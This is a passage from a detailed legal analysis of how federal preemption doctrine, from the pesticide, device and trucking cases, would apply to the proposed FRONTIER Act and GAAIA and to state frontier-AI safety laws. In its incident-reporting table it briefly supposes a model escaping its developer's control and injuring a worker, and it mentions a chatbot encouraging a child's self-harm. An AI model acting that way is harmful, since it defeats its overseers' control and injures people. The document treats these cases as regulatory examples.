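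In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers sued over a weedkiller called Strongarm. Dow's label recommended it wherever peanuts grow, but the farmers said it stunted their crop in alkaline soil. The Supreme Court held that their fraud and failure-to-warn claims would survive if Texas law demanded no more than the federal ban on misbranding. The two laws did not have to use the same words, but the trial judge would have to make sure the jury applied an equivalent standard. The Court also held that a state rule is not a labeling requirement just because it is likely to make a company change its label. For example, a verdict that a product is badly designed may persuade the company to add a warning, but the company can respond in other ways.

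Courts then had to apply the parallel-requirement rule to a much larger set of lawsuits. Thousands of people sued Monsanto, which makes the weedkiller Roundup, alleging that its active ingredient, glyphosate, had given them cancer and that the label should have warned them. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer and had approved labels without a warning.

Monsanto argued that the approved label was itself a federal requirement. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021) and upheld a California verdict of about $25 million. It compared California's duty to warn with FIFRA's general ban on misbranding, found them consistent, and held that the EPA's approvals did not have the force of law. The Eleventh Circuit reached the same result for Georgia law in *Carson v. Monsanto* (2024). Six months later, in *Schaffner v. Monsanto* (2024),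 the Third Circuit reached the opposite result. It treated the approved label as the requirement, relying on an EPA regulation that forbids a manufacturer to change an approved label without the agency's permission.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The Supreme Court sided with the Third Circuit in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided 7–2 on June 25, 2026. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million for Monsanto's failure to warn, and a state appeals court upheld the award because Missouri and federal law both required adequate warnings.

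Justice Kavanaugh wrote that this comparison was made at "far too high a level of generality". To register Roundup, the EPA had to decide that its label contained every necessary health warning. Federal regulations then required Monsanto to use that label until the agency approved or ordered a change. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning as well, so the state duty was both additional to and different from the federal one. Kavanaugh treated *Riegel* as settling the matter, because the device and pesticide clauses are nearly identical and both agencies examine safety before a product goes on sale.

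The majority distinguished *Bates*, the peanut case, rather than overruling it. It reasoned that the EPA does not review how well a pesticide works when it registers one, so the agency's approval of Strongarm's label did not address whether the product would stunt crops.

In dissent, Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, relied on a FIFRA provision under which registration is not a defense to any offense under the act. If a registered pesticide can still be misbranded, she argued, approval of its label cannot settle what federal law requires. For example, she noted that the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999, then found that the product could leak or spray onto users who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto for misbranding. She also thought that lawsuits help keep labels current by pushing companies to look for dangers the agency has missed.

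Kavanaugh answered that the provision concerns federal enforcement, not state lawsuits, and that it would be unfair to punish a company for using the label the government required. Anyone with new evidence can petition the EPA to change a label. How much Jackson's objection matters in practice depends on how quickly the EPA responds to such evidence. That speed matters a good deal for AI because the technology changes so fast.

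The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the ruling to apply to other products covered by similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Wiley's alert, *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), describes the holding more narrowly, as covering health warnings that the EPA found unnecessary after assessing the product's data. The two accounts are compatible, because the Court's method can be applied to any statute with this wording, but a company relying on another statute would still have to show that a federal agency had made a comparable decision.

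FIFRA lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, and the Supreme Court noted that a state could ban a pesticide outright. Strangely, the ruling therefore allows Missouri to ban the sale of Roundup but not to require Monsanto to add a sentence to the label.

### When only "inconsistent" state law falls

Congress sometimes uses a weaker phrase to preempt state law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the act's treatment of the same activities. The FTC enforces the act, and state attorneys general can sue under it in federal court, but parents cannot sue under it.

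In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a group of children, through their parents, used state law to get around that last restriction. They sued under the laws of several states, alleging that Google tracked them on YouTube without their parents' consent to show them targeted advertising. Google argued that private lawsuits were inconsistent with Congress's decision to leave enforcement to public officials.

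The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. It read "inconsistent" in its ordinary sense of contradictory or incompatible, and held that a state may forbid the same conduct that Congress forbids and let private people sue over it. The FTC supported that reading. The decision covers state laws that match the federal act and does not settle how far a state may go beyond it. Still, a state rule does not contradict a federal one merely by being stricter, so "inconsistent" should leave states more room than "in addition to".

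### A state copy of a federal AI duty

The FRONTIER Act contains none of these phrases. But if a court agreed with the developers that "new" in section 9(b) means additional to the federal duties, the device and pesticide cases would become the closest precedents, and states could keep any duty that matched a federal one.

States could also attach their own penalties. *Bates* allows a state to make violating a federal labeling rule a state offense and to punish it under state law. By the same reasoning, New York could fine a developer up to $3 million for repeatedly failing to publish the safety framework that federal law requires. The RAISE Act's demand that developers describe their approach "in detail" would not by itself lead to preemption, since state and federal wording do not have to match. The phrase would become a problem if New York's regulator used it to demand content that federal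 law did not require.

State incident-reporting rules that match federal ones are harder to defend against preemption than matching labeling rules. A single label can satisfy two identical labeling rules, but if federal law requires a report to the Commerce Department and New York requires the same report to its own office, the developer has to file twice. A developer could fairly call the second filing an additional requirement, even if the form, deadline and facts were identical.

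A state could avoid the problem by punishing only the failure to file the federal report. California's provision for designating a federal reporting standard comes close to this. New York's version still requires a copy of each report. Sending one takes almost no effort, but under *Gobeille* even a small burden can be preempted. New York could drop that requirement and have its attorney general opt in to the federal reports instead.

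Audits fall somewhere between the two. In the bill as published by the U.S. House, the yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while Illinois's audit checks compliance with state requirements. Under the approach in *Bates*, a state requirement is preempted only to the extent that it differs from the federal one, so a court could let Illinois enforce the part of its audit that overlaps with the federal audit and strike the rest. Illinois would then be enforcing little more than the federal audit, but with a state fine for violations.

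### Whether accepting a framework creates a "requirement"

After *Durnell*, a developer may want to argue that its safety framework is equivalent to Roundup's label. The developer would say that if the federal government has accepted the framework, a state that demands stronger safeguards is demanding something different. The argument depends on what the government did when it accepted the framework.

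| | Who judged its safety | Can the company change it without permission? | Did federal law preempt state safety claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohr's pacemaker | Nobody at the FDA, which compared it with an older device | Yes, unless the change could significantly affect safety | No |
| Riegel's catheter | The FDA | Not if the change affects safety | Yes |
| Roundup's label | The EPA | Not the hazard warnings | Yes |
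| A framework under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | Yes, but it must publish a justification for a major change within 30 days | Undecided |

On this comparison, the framework is closest to the pacemaker. Section 4(a) of the bill requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but does not require a federal official to approve it. The developer's best argument is that federal law would hold it to its framework much as it holds Monsanto to its label. But a developer could rewrite its framework and explain the change afterward, whereas Monsanto cannot rewrite its hazard warnings when it likes.

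The bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those rules would plainly be federal requirements, so under a clause like FIFRA's a state could not contradict or add to them, even though they are minimums. A developer may do more than the rules demand, but whether a state may make it do so depends on the preemption clause.

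How much state law the regulations would displace depends on how specific they are. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow. If the rules only repeated the statute's list of topics, a state could argue, as Lohr did, that they were too general to preempt anything. If the Under Secretary studied a safeguard, such as outside testing before release, and decided that developers did not need it, the case would look more like *Durnell*. If the Under Secretary never considered the safeguard, the argument for preemption would be weaker, because the EPA's failure to examine Strongarm's effect on peanuts did not bar the farmers' claims.

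The depth of review also depends on staff and money. A critic writing on the forum LessWrong, in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, expects the bill to produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". If so, developers would get less protection from state law than they may hope for, because an office that examined little would make few decisions that a court could treat as requirements.

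Developers in the bill's top tier would have a stronger argument, because each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) that would make a real safety judgment. But the IVO would be a private company, and the federal official would approve its plan for assessing developers, not any developer's model. No Supreme Court decision on these clauses has treated a private assessor's opinion as a federal requirement. A developer's argument would improve if federal law required the developer to carry out the corrective actions its IVO prescribed.

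A state that tried to copy the standard the IVO applies could run into trouble. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a state also required "adequate" mitigation but told its courts to consider only the danger. A very useful model could then pass the federal test and fail the state's, even though the two laws sound alike. Monsanto made a similar argument in *Durnell*, because FIFRA weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits and Missouri juries do not have to. Jackson thought the company had raised the argument too late, and the majority did not need it to decide the case.

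### Companies that federal law does not cover

Some developers would have state duties but no federal ones. For example, if a company counts as a large developer in California but not under the FRONTIER Act, state law, but not federal law, would require it to publish a framework.

Whether California could still require a framework from smaller developers depends on a small difference in wording. The device clause covers a state requirement that differs from a federal requirement "applicable" to the device, so if no federal requirement applies, the state rule stands. The pesticide clause bars any labeling requirement in addition to those the act imposes, and a developer could argue that when the act imposes nothing, every state requirement is additional. For AI, the device wording would let states regulate smaller developers, while the pesticide wording could leave those developers with no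 framework rule at all.

The gap could grow over time because the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If the computing threshold rose from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, the federal system would no longer cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the three state systems still would.

### Federal floors

Congress can avoid most of these comparisons by letting states require more than federal law does. For example, the federal health-privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), normally preempts a state law that is "contrary" to it. But a contrary state law on the privacy of health information survives if it is "more stringent".

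Under the regulation, a state law is contrary if nobody can comply with both it and the federal rule, or if it obstructs the federal purpose. It is more stringent if, for example, it restricts a disclosure that the federal rule allows, or gives patients greater access to their own records. California gives patients copies of their records within 15 days of a request, while the federal rule generally allows 30. A clinic can obey both by meeting the shorter deadline, so California's law stands.

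A state law meant to help people can also fall below the federal floor. Florida required nursing homes to give a dead resident's records to a spouse or certain other relatives who asked for them. Some homes refused because federal law protected the records from people who were not the resident's legal representative. In *Opis Management Resources v. Secretary* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit sided with the homes. Florida's law was more generous to relatives, but it fell below the floor because it gave residents less privacy than the federal rule did.

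As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing stricter duties than the federal ones on the three subjects its preemption clause covers. Limiting the clause to those subjects addressed the main concern of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill, according to a press release from Trahan's office reproduced by Capitol Releases.

Trahan's November revision would turn the act into a federal floor, letting states keep or adopt stronger protections. Illinois could then require more auditing than the federal law does, and New York could require faster reporting. Developers would still owe every federal duty, even in a state with no AI law. The revision has not replaced the July text.

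A federal floor burdens developers because they usually release a model nationwide and publish one framework for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules on testing or disclosure may in practice bind them everywhere. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for frontier AI, argues for a single preemptive statute because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The burden is smaller where state laws have the same requirements, as the three frontier laws mostly do now. It would grow if one state required a design that another prohibited.

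The main argument for a federal floor is that Congress may set the standard too low. If that standard is a ceiling, no state can correct the mistake or try a stricter rule that the rest of the country could learn from. This matters more when the federal office is new and the technology is changing quickly. But a floor also lets a state impose a badly designed rule on a company whose model is used mostly elsewhere.

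### Which law is stronger

If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are above it. This is easy when the laws differ in one respect. If federal law allows 72 hours for a report and a state allows 24, the state's rule is stronger. It is much harder when each law is stricter than the other in some respect.

Under the FRONTIER Act, unlike the three state laws, a developer must report stolen weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. Suppose New York kept its narrower definition but shortened its deadline to 24 hours for every incident, while federal law allowed 72:

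| Incident | Federal duty | New York's duty in this example |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within 72 hours | None |
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures a worker | Report within 72 hours | Report within 24 hours |

New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but covers fewer kinds of incidents. A judge who compared the laws as a whole would have to decide whether learning of an injury two days sooner matters more than learning of a theft at all, and there is no legal rule for weighing them. Comparing the laws provision by provision is no better, because the judge would keep New York's deadline and discard its definition. A developer might then have to report every theft to New York within 24 hours, a duty that neither legislature enacted.

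The simplest method is to look at each incident separately. For the theft, the developer files only the federal report. For the injury, it files with New York within one day and with the federal office within three. The developer can obey both laws, so nobody has to decide which is stronger overall. HIPAA's rule often works this way because a state law has to be more stringent only if it is contrary to the federal rule. Under that wording, even California's weaker 15-day deadline would survive alongside a federal 72-hour deadline, because it does not excuse anyone from meeting the federal one.

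If Congress instead saved only laws that are "more protective" than the federal act, without the first step, California's reporting rule would probably be preempted, even though a developer could easily obey it. Whether New York's rule survived would depend on the judge's method.

Comparing the lengths of deadlines can also mislead because they start at different moments. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while New York's runs from when the developer has reason to believe one occurred. If a developer has reason to believe on Wednesday that its model caused an injury, a 72-hour deadline starting then expires on Saturday. A 48-hour deadline that starts only when the developer confirms the finding might not expire until the following week.

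Sometimes state and federal law differ on what to protect. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact sensitive information from what they publish. If a state required them to publish their audit reports in full, the public would learn more about a company's weaknesses, but so would anyone hoping to steal its models. The state law would be stronger on disclosure but weaker on security, and a judge could not rank it against the federal law without first deciding which of those goals mattered more to Congress.

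## What a savings clause preserves

The federal health-privacy rule preserves state laws that are stricter than it is. Most savings clauses instead preserve whole categories of state law, whether or not the state rules are stricter than the federal ones. For example, if the Ladder Act left building sites to the states, a lax state rule for building sites would survive along with a strict one.

Congress usually preserves one or more of the four categories in the table below. Common law is the body of rules that judges develop case by case, such as the duty to take reasonable care.

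| What Congress preserves | Older example | FRONTIER Act | GAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally applicable laws | CAN-SPAM Act: state laws not specific to email | Yes, if they do not target AI developers | Yes |
| Injury claims under state common law | Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 | No separate exception | Yes |
| A named subject | Trucking statute of 1994: motor vehicle safety | AI use and deployment; protection of minors | AI use and deployment |
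| The state's own purchasing | The appliance statute from the Berkeley case: energy standards for products a state buys | Yes | Only as a form of AI use |

A state law needs an exception only if the express ban would otherwise cover it. The FRONTIER Act's ban applies to three subjects (transparency, auditing and incident reporting), so most state AI laws would not need one. GAAIA's ban on laws "specifically regulating" model development is broader, so more state laws would depend on its exceptions.

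### The licensing exception in *Whiting*

In 1976 the Supreme Court let California fine employers who knowingly hired immigrants without work authorization. In 1986 Congress passed an immigration statute that bars states from imposing "civil or criminal sanctions" on such employers "other than through licensing and similar laws".

Arizona used the exception in 2007 to create a penalty harsher than a fine. For a first knowing violation, a court could suspend a company's business licenses for up to ten days. For a second knowing violation at the same location during the company's probation, the court had to permanently revoke the licenses there. Arizona defined "license" to include articles of incorporation. Business and civil rights groups sued, arguing that a law that only takes licenses away is not a licensing law, and that Congress had meant to preserve only the existing state licensing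 of farm labor contractors.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Arizona's law 5 to 3. Chief Justice Roberts found neither limit in the text and refused to look for one in the committee reports. Justice Breyer, dissenting, worried that employers would discriminate against some workers rather than risk the "business death penalty". Roberts replied that only knowing or intentional violations counted, and that Congress had not reserved the large sanctions for the federal government.

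The savings clause did not end the case, because the Court separately considered the challengers' argument that Arizona's law conflicted with federal immigration law. Arizona had copied the federal definition of an unauthorized worker, and its courts could consider only the federal government's finding about a worker's status. Four justices thought it made little sense for Congress to preserve the states' licensing power but forbid them to use it. Justice Thomas, the fifth vote, agreed with the result but did not join that part of the opinion.

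Arizona also required employers to check new hires through E-Verify, a federal database that was voluntary for most employers. That rule survived without relying on the licensing exception, because Congress had limited only the federal government's power to make E-Verify mandatory.

### Truck brokers and the safety exception

The trucking provisions of a 1994 aviation law bar state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and freight brokers, who find trucking companies for businesses with goods to ship. But they preserve the states' "safety regulatory authority" with respect to motor vehicles.

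Everyone agreed that a person hit by a truck could sue the trucking company under state law, but the federal appeals courts split on whether the person could also sue the broker that had picked the company. The Ninth Circuit allowed suits against brokers in 2020, and the Sixth joined it in 2025. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits rejected them in 2023, reasoning that a broker's choice of company was too far removed from the trucks.

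Shawn Montgomery's case settled the question. He had stopped his tractor-trailer at the side of an Illinois road when a truck veered off course and hit it, and he lost a leg. He sued the broker, C.H. Robinson, for negligently hiring the trucking company, which had a "conditional" federal safety rating because of problems including its drivers' qualifications and its crash rate.

On May 14, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Montgomery in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. Justice Barrett reasoned that a state regulates safety through its common law as well as its statutes, which even the broker conceded. She read "with respect to" to mean "concerns", so a duty to take care in choosing a trucking company is "with respect to" motor vehicles because it concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

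C.H. Robinson objected that this reading would leave almost nothing of the ban. Barrett answered that the exception saves only safety rules, and that many state rules on prices and routes have nothing to do with safety. The broker's better argument was that another part of the statute bars states from regulating brokers on trips within a single state and contains no safety exception. Montgomery's reading therefore gives states more power over brokers on interstate trips than on local ones, which is backwards. Barrett conceded that the difference was hard to explain but preferred to "live with the mystery" rather than rewrite the text.

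Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, thought the case was closer. He called "with respect to" an elastic phrase and relied on the statute's purpose, to deregulate the economics of trucking and not its safety. Federal law says almost nothing about how brokers should check a trucking company's safety. He doubted that Congress would have used such indirect wording to leave brokers in a "black hole" with no meaningful safety regulation.

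Kavanaugh's argument would help a state defend its AI laws wherever federal law leaves a danger unregulated. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would regulate catastrophic risk but not a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A judge who followed Kavanaugh would therefore hesitate to find that Congress had removed the state remedy without saying so.

Barrett's definition could help developers, though, because the FRONTIER Act's ban covers state duties "with respect to" its three subjects. The Court had said in *Dan's City*, the towing case, that the trucking statute's reference to the "transportation of property" greatly limits what the statute preempts. In *Montgomery* it explained in a footnote that "with respect to" does not itself have that effect. A developer would therefore only have to show that the state duty concerns one of the three subjects, and a state would have to rely on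 how narrowly Congress defined them.

### What counts as a generally applicable law

Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws often exempt generally applicable laws, but experts disagree about which laws qualify. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, says the only certainty is that such a law does not single out AI, so SB 53 probably doesn't qualify. He found little help in existing decisions for harder cases and expects courts to reach different conclusions.

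One of his hard cases is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which prohibits the unauthorized commercial use of a performer's voice, whatever technology produces the copy. The act never mentions AI, but it was a response to AI making convincing copies easy to produce. A judge who looks only at the text would call it generally applicable, but one who considers why the legislature passed it might not.

Judges have faced the same choice in cases about religion. After a Santeria church announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city banned ritual animal sacrifice. Its ordinances did not name Santeria, but they exempted almost every other way of killing animals. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court held that they were not generally applicable. As a First Amendment case, it would not bind a court interpreting a preemption statute, but it shows that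 neutral wording does not always make a law generally applicable.

Tennessee has a better case than Hialeah because its law restricts much more than AI. A sound engineer who assembled a fake song from old recordings could violate it too. Singers could also bring similar claims long before generative AI existed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which a backup singer imitated her voice.

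A court could ask whether the law would still restrict anybody if AI did not exist. That question helps with two state laws that Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, thought the proposed ten-year moratorium might have voided, despite its exemption for generally applicable laws:

- **Texas's data privacy act** lets people opt out of fully automated profiling that leads to important decisions about them. It would still apply to a lender that used a simple formula, so it looks general.
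- **Maine's limits on facial surveillance by public officials** cover facial recognition of every kind, but modern facial recognition is nearly all AI. Without AI, the law would have little left to restrict.

The test is too simple for a law that applies to everyone but burdens AI companies far more than others. Bullock lists such laws as another unresolved category.

The ELVIS Act would probably not need the exemption under either House text. It has nothing to do with the FRONTIER Act's three subjects. GAAIA's ban covers development, while the ELVIS Act restricts people who publish voice copies or distribute tools made mainly to produce them.

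### The FRONTIER Act's four exceptions

Section 9(c) of the bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of state authority that section 9 does not affect.

**Generally applicable laws** survive if they "do not target artificial intelligence developers". Every state already requires companies to notify people whose personal data is stolen, and many also require a report to a state official. If hackers stole customer records and model weights from a developer in one attack, the developer's report to the state might count as AI incident reporting, but the state could still require it because the notification law applies to companies of every kind.

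An attorney general would be in a weaker position if they issued guidelines on what a general consumer law requires AI developers to disclose about catastrophic risk. The guidelines would target developers even though the law does not. In *Morales*, Texas tried and failed to enforce similar guidelines against airlines, but the federal airline statute has no exception for general laws.

States also keep the power to regulate **the use and deployment of AI systems**, but only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A duty on the company using a model can still put pressure on the company that built it. Illinois, for example, prohibits employers from using AI in employment decisions if it causes discrimination. An employer cannot retrain its supplier's model, so it will ask the supplier to fix the problem.

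*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that labor and civil rights protections inevitably reach the developer because deployers have no access to the training data or the weights. This is overstated, because an employer can test a tool's results, have a person make the decision or buy a different tool. The supplier may lose a customer, but Illinois has not ordered it to do anything. In *Travelers*, the hospital surcharge case, New York likewise put pressure on benefit plans without giving them orders.

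The exception would not apply, however, to a state law that forbids employers to use any model whose developer has not passed an outside audit, because under the functional test from the slaughterhouse case that law is a command to developers. But the express ban reaches the law only if the audit covers catastrophic risk, so the state can still require an audit that covers only hiring bias.

The bill's definition of a developer complicates this exception. It covers any entity that trains or owns a model, even for internal use, and excludes only companies that are "solely" deployers. A hospital that trains its own diagnostic model would be both a developer and a deployer. The state could regulate how the hospital uses the model on patients but would have to be more careful with rules about training it.

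**The protection of minors** is the broadest exception. It covers laws specifically relating to harms to minors from the use of AI systems, including rules on sexual content, self-harm and parental controls. The condition about developers does not apply here. If a state forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the law should survive even if no filter works well enough and a company has to retrain its model, because the exception does not depend on how the company complies.

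A state could even require developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, although those reports would otherwise fall under incident reporting. But declaring that children would benefit would not save a general audit of catastrophic risk, because such an audit does not relate specifically to minors.

**Government purchasing and use** of AI is the last exception. A state could refuse to buy a model unless its developer published a safety framework, even though it could not impose that duty by law. But a state can also use its purchasing power to regulate. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred state agencies from buying from repeat violators of federal labor law, because the state was trying to punish the violations rather than get a better deal. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let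 a Massachusetts agency set labor terms for a construction project it was managing.

The FRONTIER Act's exception would protect more than those cases do, because its wording covers any law "governing the procurement" of AI. A developer could still object if a state demanded audits of all the developer's models, including ones the state had no plans to buy. The exception refers to purchasing by "State governments", so a city that wanted to set its own conditions might have to rely on *Boston Harbor*.

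### GAAIA's line between development and deployment

GAAIA's section 121 would not preempt generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, or laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the draft's official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office's FAQ describes laws on use or deployment as those covering activities that occur "upon or after" a model's deployment, including offering and distributing AI products. Its examples of general laws include those on civil rights, workplace protections, copyright, child sexual abuse material and privacy.

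One state law could therefore survive preemption while another aimed at the same harm does not. Texas could still prosecute someone under its ordinary criminal law for possessing child sexual abuse material made with AI, but it would probably lose its AI-specific ban on developing a system intended to produce such material.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the question of where development ends and deployment begins. Trahan's office put California's SB 942 on both sides of that line and expected GAAIA to preempt part of it. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. The office may have divided the law because a company can add some watermarks after a model produces an image, or it can train the model to produce them.

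GAAIA has no exception for minors, so the chatbot law from the earlier example is much harder to defend under it. On Bullock's functional reading of the draft, the law would probably be preempted. The state would answer that it regulates which products a company offers to children, which Congress expressly left to the states. A company that did not want to retrain its model could stop serving minors, but a judge might consider that option no better than telling a slaughterhouse to stop selling meat in California.

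*Montgomery* gives the state some support. The trucking exception applied even though the broker was one step removed from the truck, and the Court was not worried that the exception would nullify the ban as long as the ban still covered other rules. GAAIA's ban would still cover state rules on training data, safety thresholds and release decisions. A judge could reasonably distinguish a law that specifies how a product must behave when a child uses it from one that specifies how a company must train it. The chatbot law would survive under that distinction, but GAAIA's wording does not require a judge to draw it.

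### Injury suits against developers

Congress often leaves room for injured people to sue. In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker because the propeller had no guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act bars states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differs from the federal one, but its savings clause provides that complying with federal standards does not relieve anyone of liability under common law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit, reasoning that "a law or regulation" most naturally means a statute or rule, and that the savings clause would make little sense if no common-law claims survived.

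People have begun to bring such suits against AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her claims included negligence and product liability.

GAAIA would preserve suits of this kind, because its exception for common-law remedies includes product liability claims. A jury could therefore find a developer negligent for releasing a model after too little testing, even though the state's legislature could not require the tests. In states where product liability rules are set by statute, a plaintiff might have to rely on the exemption for general laws instead.

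The FRONTIER Act does not mention common-law claims, so whether such a claim survives depends on what the plaintiff says the developer did wrong. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. If the patient's family claims that the developer should have built better safeguards, the express ban would not reach the claim, because it concerns none of the three subjects. A claim that the developer should have warned the public what its model could do is more vulnerable to preemption, because a verdict for the family would in effect require a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

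The family would argue that negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI developers. The plaintiffs in *Riegel*, the catheter case, made a similar argument, citing an FDA regulation that exempted state requirements "of general applicability". The Court found that the regulation added only confusion. But that exemption was in an agency's regulation, and its examples were rules such as electrical codes. Section 9(c) would be part of the statute itself, so the family should have a stronger claim than the Riegels did.

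A plaintiff probably could not use negligence to revive a duty that the express ban had displaced. If California could no longer require a safety framework, it would be hard to argue that a developer was negligent merely because it had not published one.

### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would take away some injury claims. Under section 5(q), an independent verification organization (IVO) would be immune under federal and state law from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materializes in a model it assessed, if it held a federal license at the time. The immunity would not cover the developer.

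The only exception is a new federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. A victim would have to sue in federal court, survive a motion to dismiss before getting access to the IVO's documents, and prove the claim by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the act and the federal guidance could not be liable. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack in which no one was injured would have no claim against the IVO.

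The immunity also leads to a strange result because a risk counts as catastrophic only above the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an IVO carelessly approved a model and 30 people died, their families could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized and sue under state law, but if 300 people died, their families would have to prove willful misconduct.

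Supporters could argue that few firms would agree to assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. The drawback is that a careless assessor has less to fear. Bullock argues that under Illinois's audit law, which has no licensing system, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit discourages developers from hiring auditors who approve everything. The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on licensing instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turned out to lack adequate protections, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out.

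### Why a saved law can still be preempted

Section 9(c) would not help the families of the 300, even though negligence is a generally applicable law, because the clause applies only to "this section", meaning section 9, and the immunity is in section 5. The main error with savings clauses is to stop checking for preemption once a state law fits one. The clause may protect the law only from the express ban next to it, while another section of the same statute, or a conflict with a federal rule, still preempts the law. The Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a savings clause does not bar conflict preemption.

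For example, suppose a state required chatbot companies to publish exactly how they stop teenagers from getting instructions for explosives, and a federal security rule required them to keep those methods secret. The exception for minors would exempt the state law from section 9(b), but the federal rule would still prevail because no company could obey both.

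## Whether federal law occupies the whole field

For AI, field preemption matters most for the state measures that the FRONTIER Act's express ban would not cover, such as an order to halt a dangerous model. If federal law occupied the field of catastrophic AI risk, it would preempt those measures too.

### Why courts rarely find an occupied field

*Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator*, the 1947 case behind the presumption against preemption, also set out the two grounds for field preemption. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that it leaves states no room to add to it, or the federal interest in the subject may be so dominant that a court assumes Congress meant to exclude the states.

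In *Arizona v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break federal rules on registering immigrants. Although a state may copy a federal labeling rule under *Bates*, the peanut farmers' case, Arizona could not copy the registration rules because Congress had occupied that whole field.

Courts usually reject field preemption because detailed federal regulation is too common to show that Congress meant to exclude state law. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), a Florida county made blood plasma donors take a breath test for alcohol and limited each donor to one collection center. A company that ran a center argued that the FDA's detailed plasma rules left no room for local ones. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that agencies normally deal with problems in detail, so if detail were enough, federal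 rules would become exclusive whenever an agency stepped in. A national interest wasn't enough either, since Congress legislates only on matters of national concern. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, the Social Security number case, the Court said it had found occupied fields only in "rare cases".

An express preemption clause makes field preemption even harder to infer, because if Congress listed what it wanted to displace, it presumably meant to leave the rest alone. Some courts had wrongly concluded that such a clause rules out implied preemption altogether. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), two trucks without antilock brakes had jackknifed in Georgia, and the victims or their families sued the manufacturers. The Supreme Court said that an express clause supports "an inference" against implied preemption but "does not establish a rule". It then considered implied preemption and let the suits proceed,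 because no federal standard on antilock brakes was in force. A developer could therefore still argue that the FRONTIER Act occupies a field wider than its express ban, but the ban would be evidence against the argument.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear safety is the best example of a field that Congress has occupied, and it shows how much state law can survive outside such a field. The federal government licenses nuclear plants and judges their safety, but a 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act preserved the states' power to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

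In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the state found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste permanently. Utilities challenged the law, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court agreed that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state moratorium based on safety would be preempted. But California said its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for replacement power. The Court accepted this explanation, declined to search for the legislators' real motives, and upheld the law. Justices Blackmun and Stevens would have let California refuse new plants on safety grounds too.

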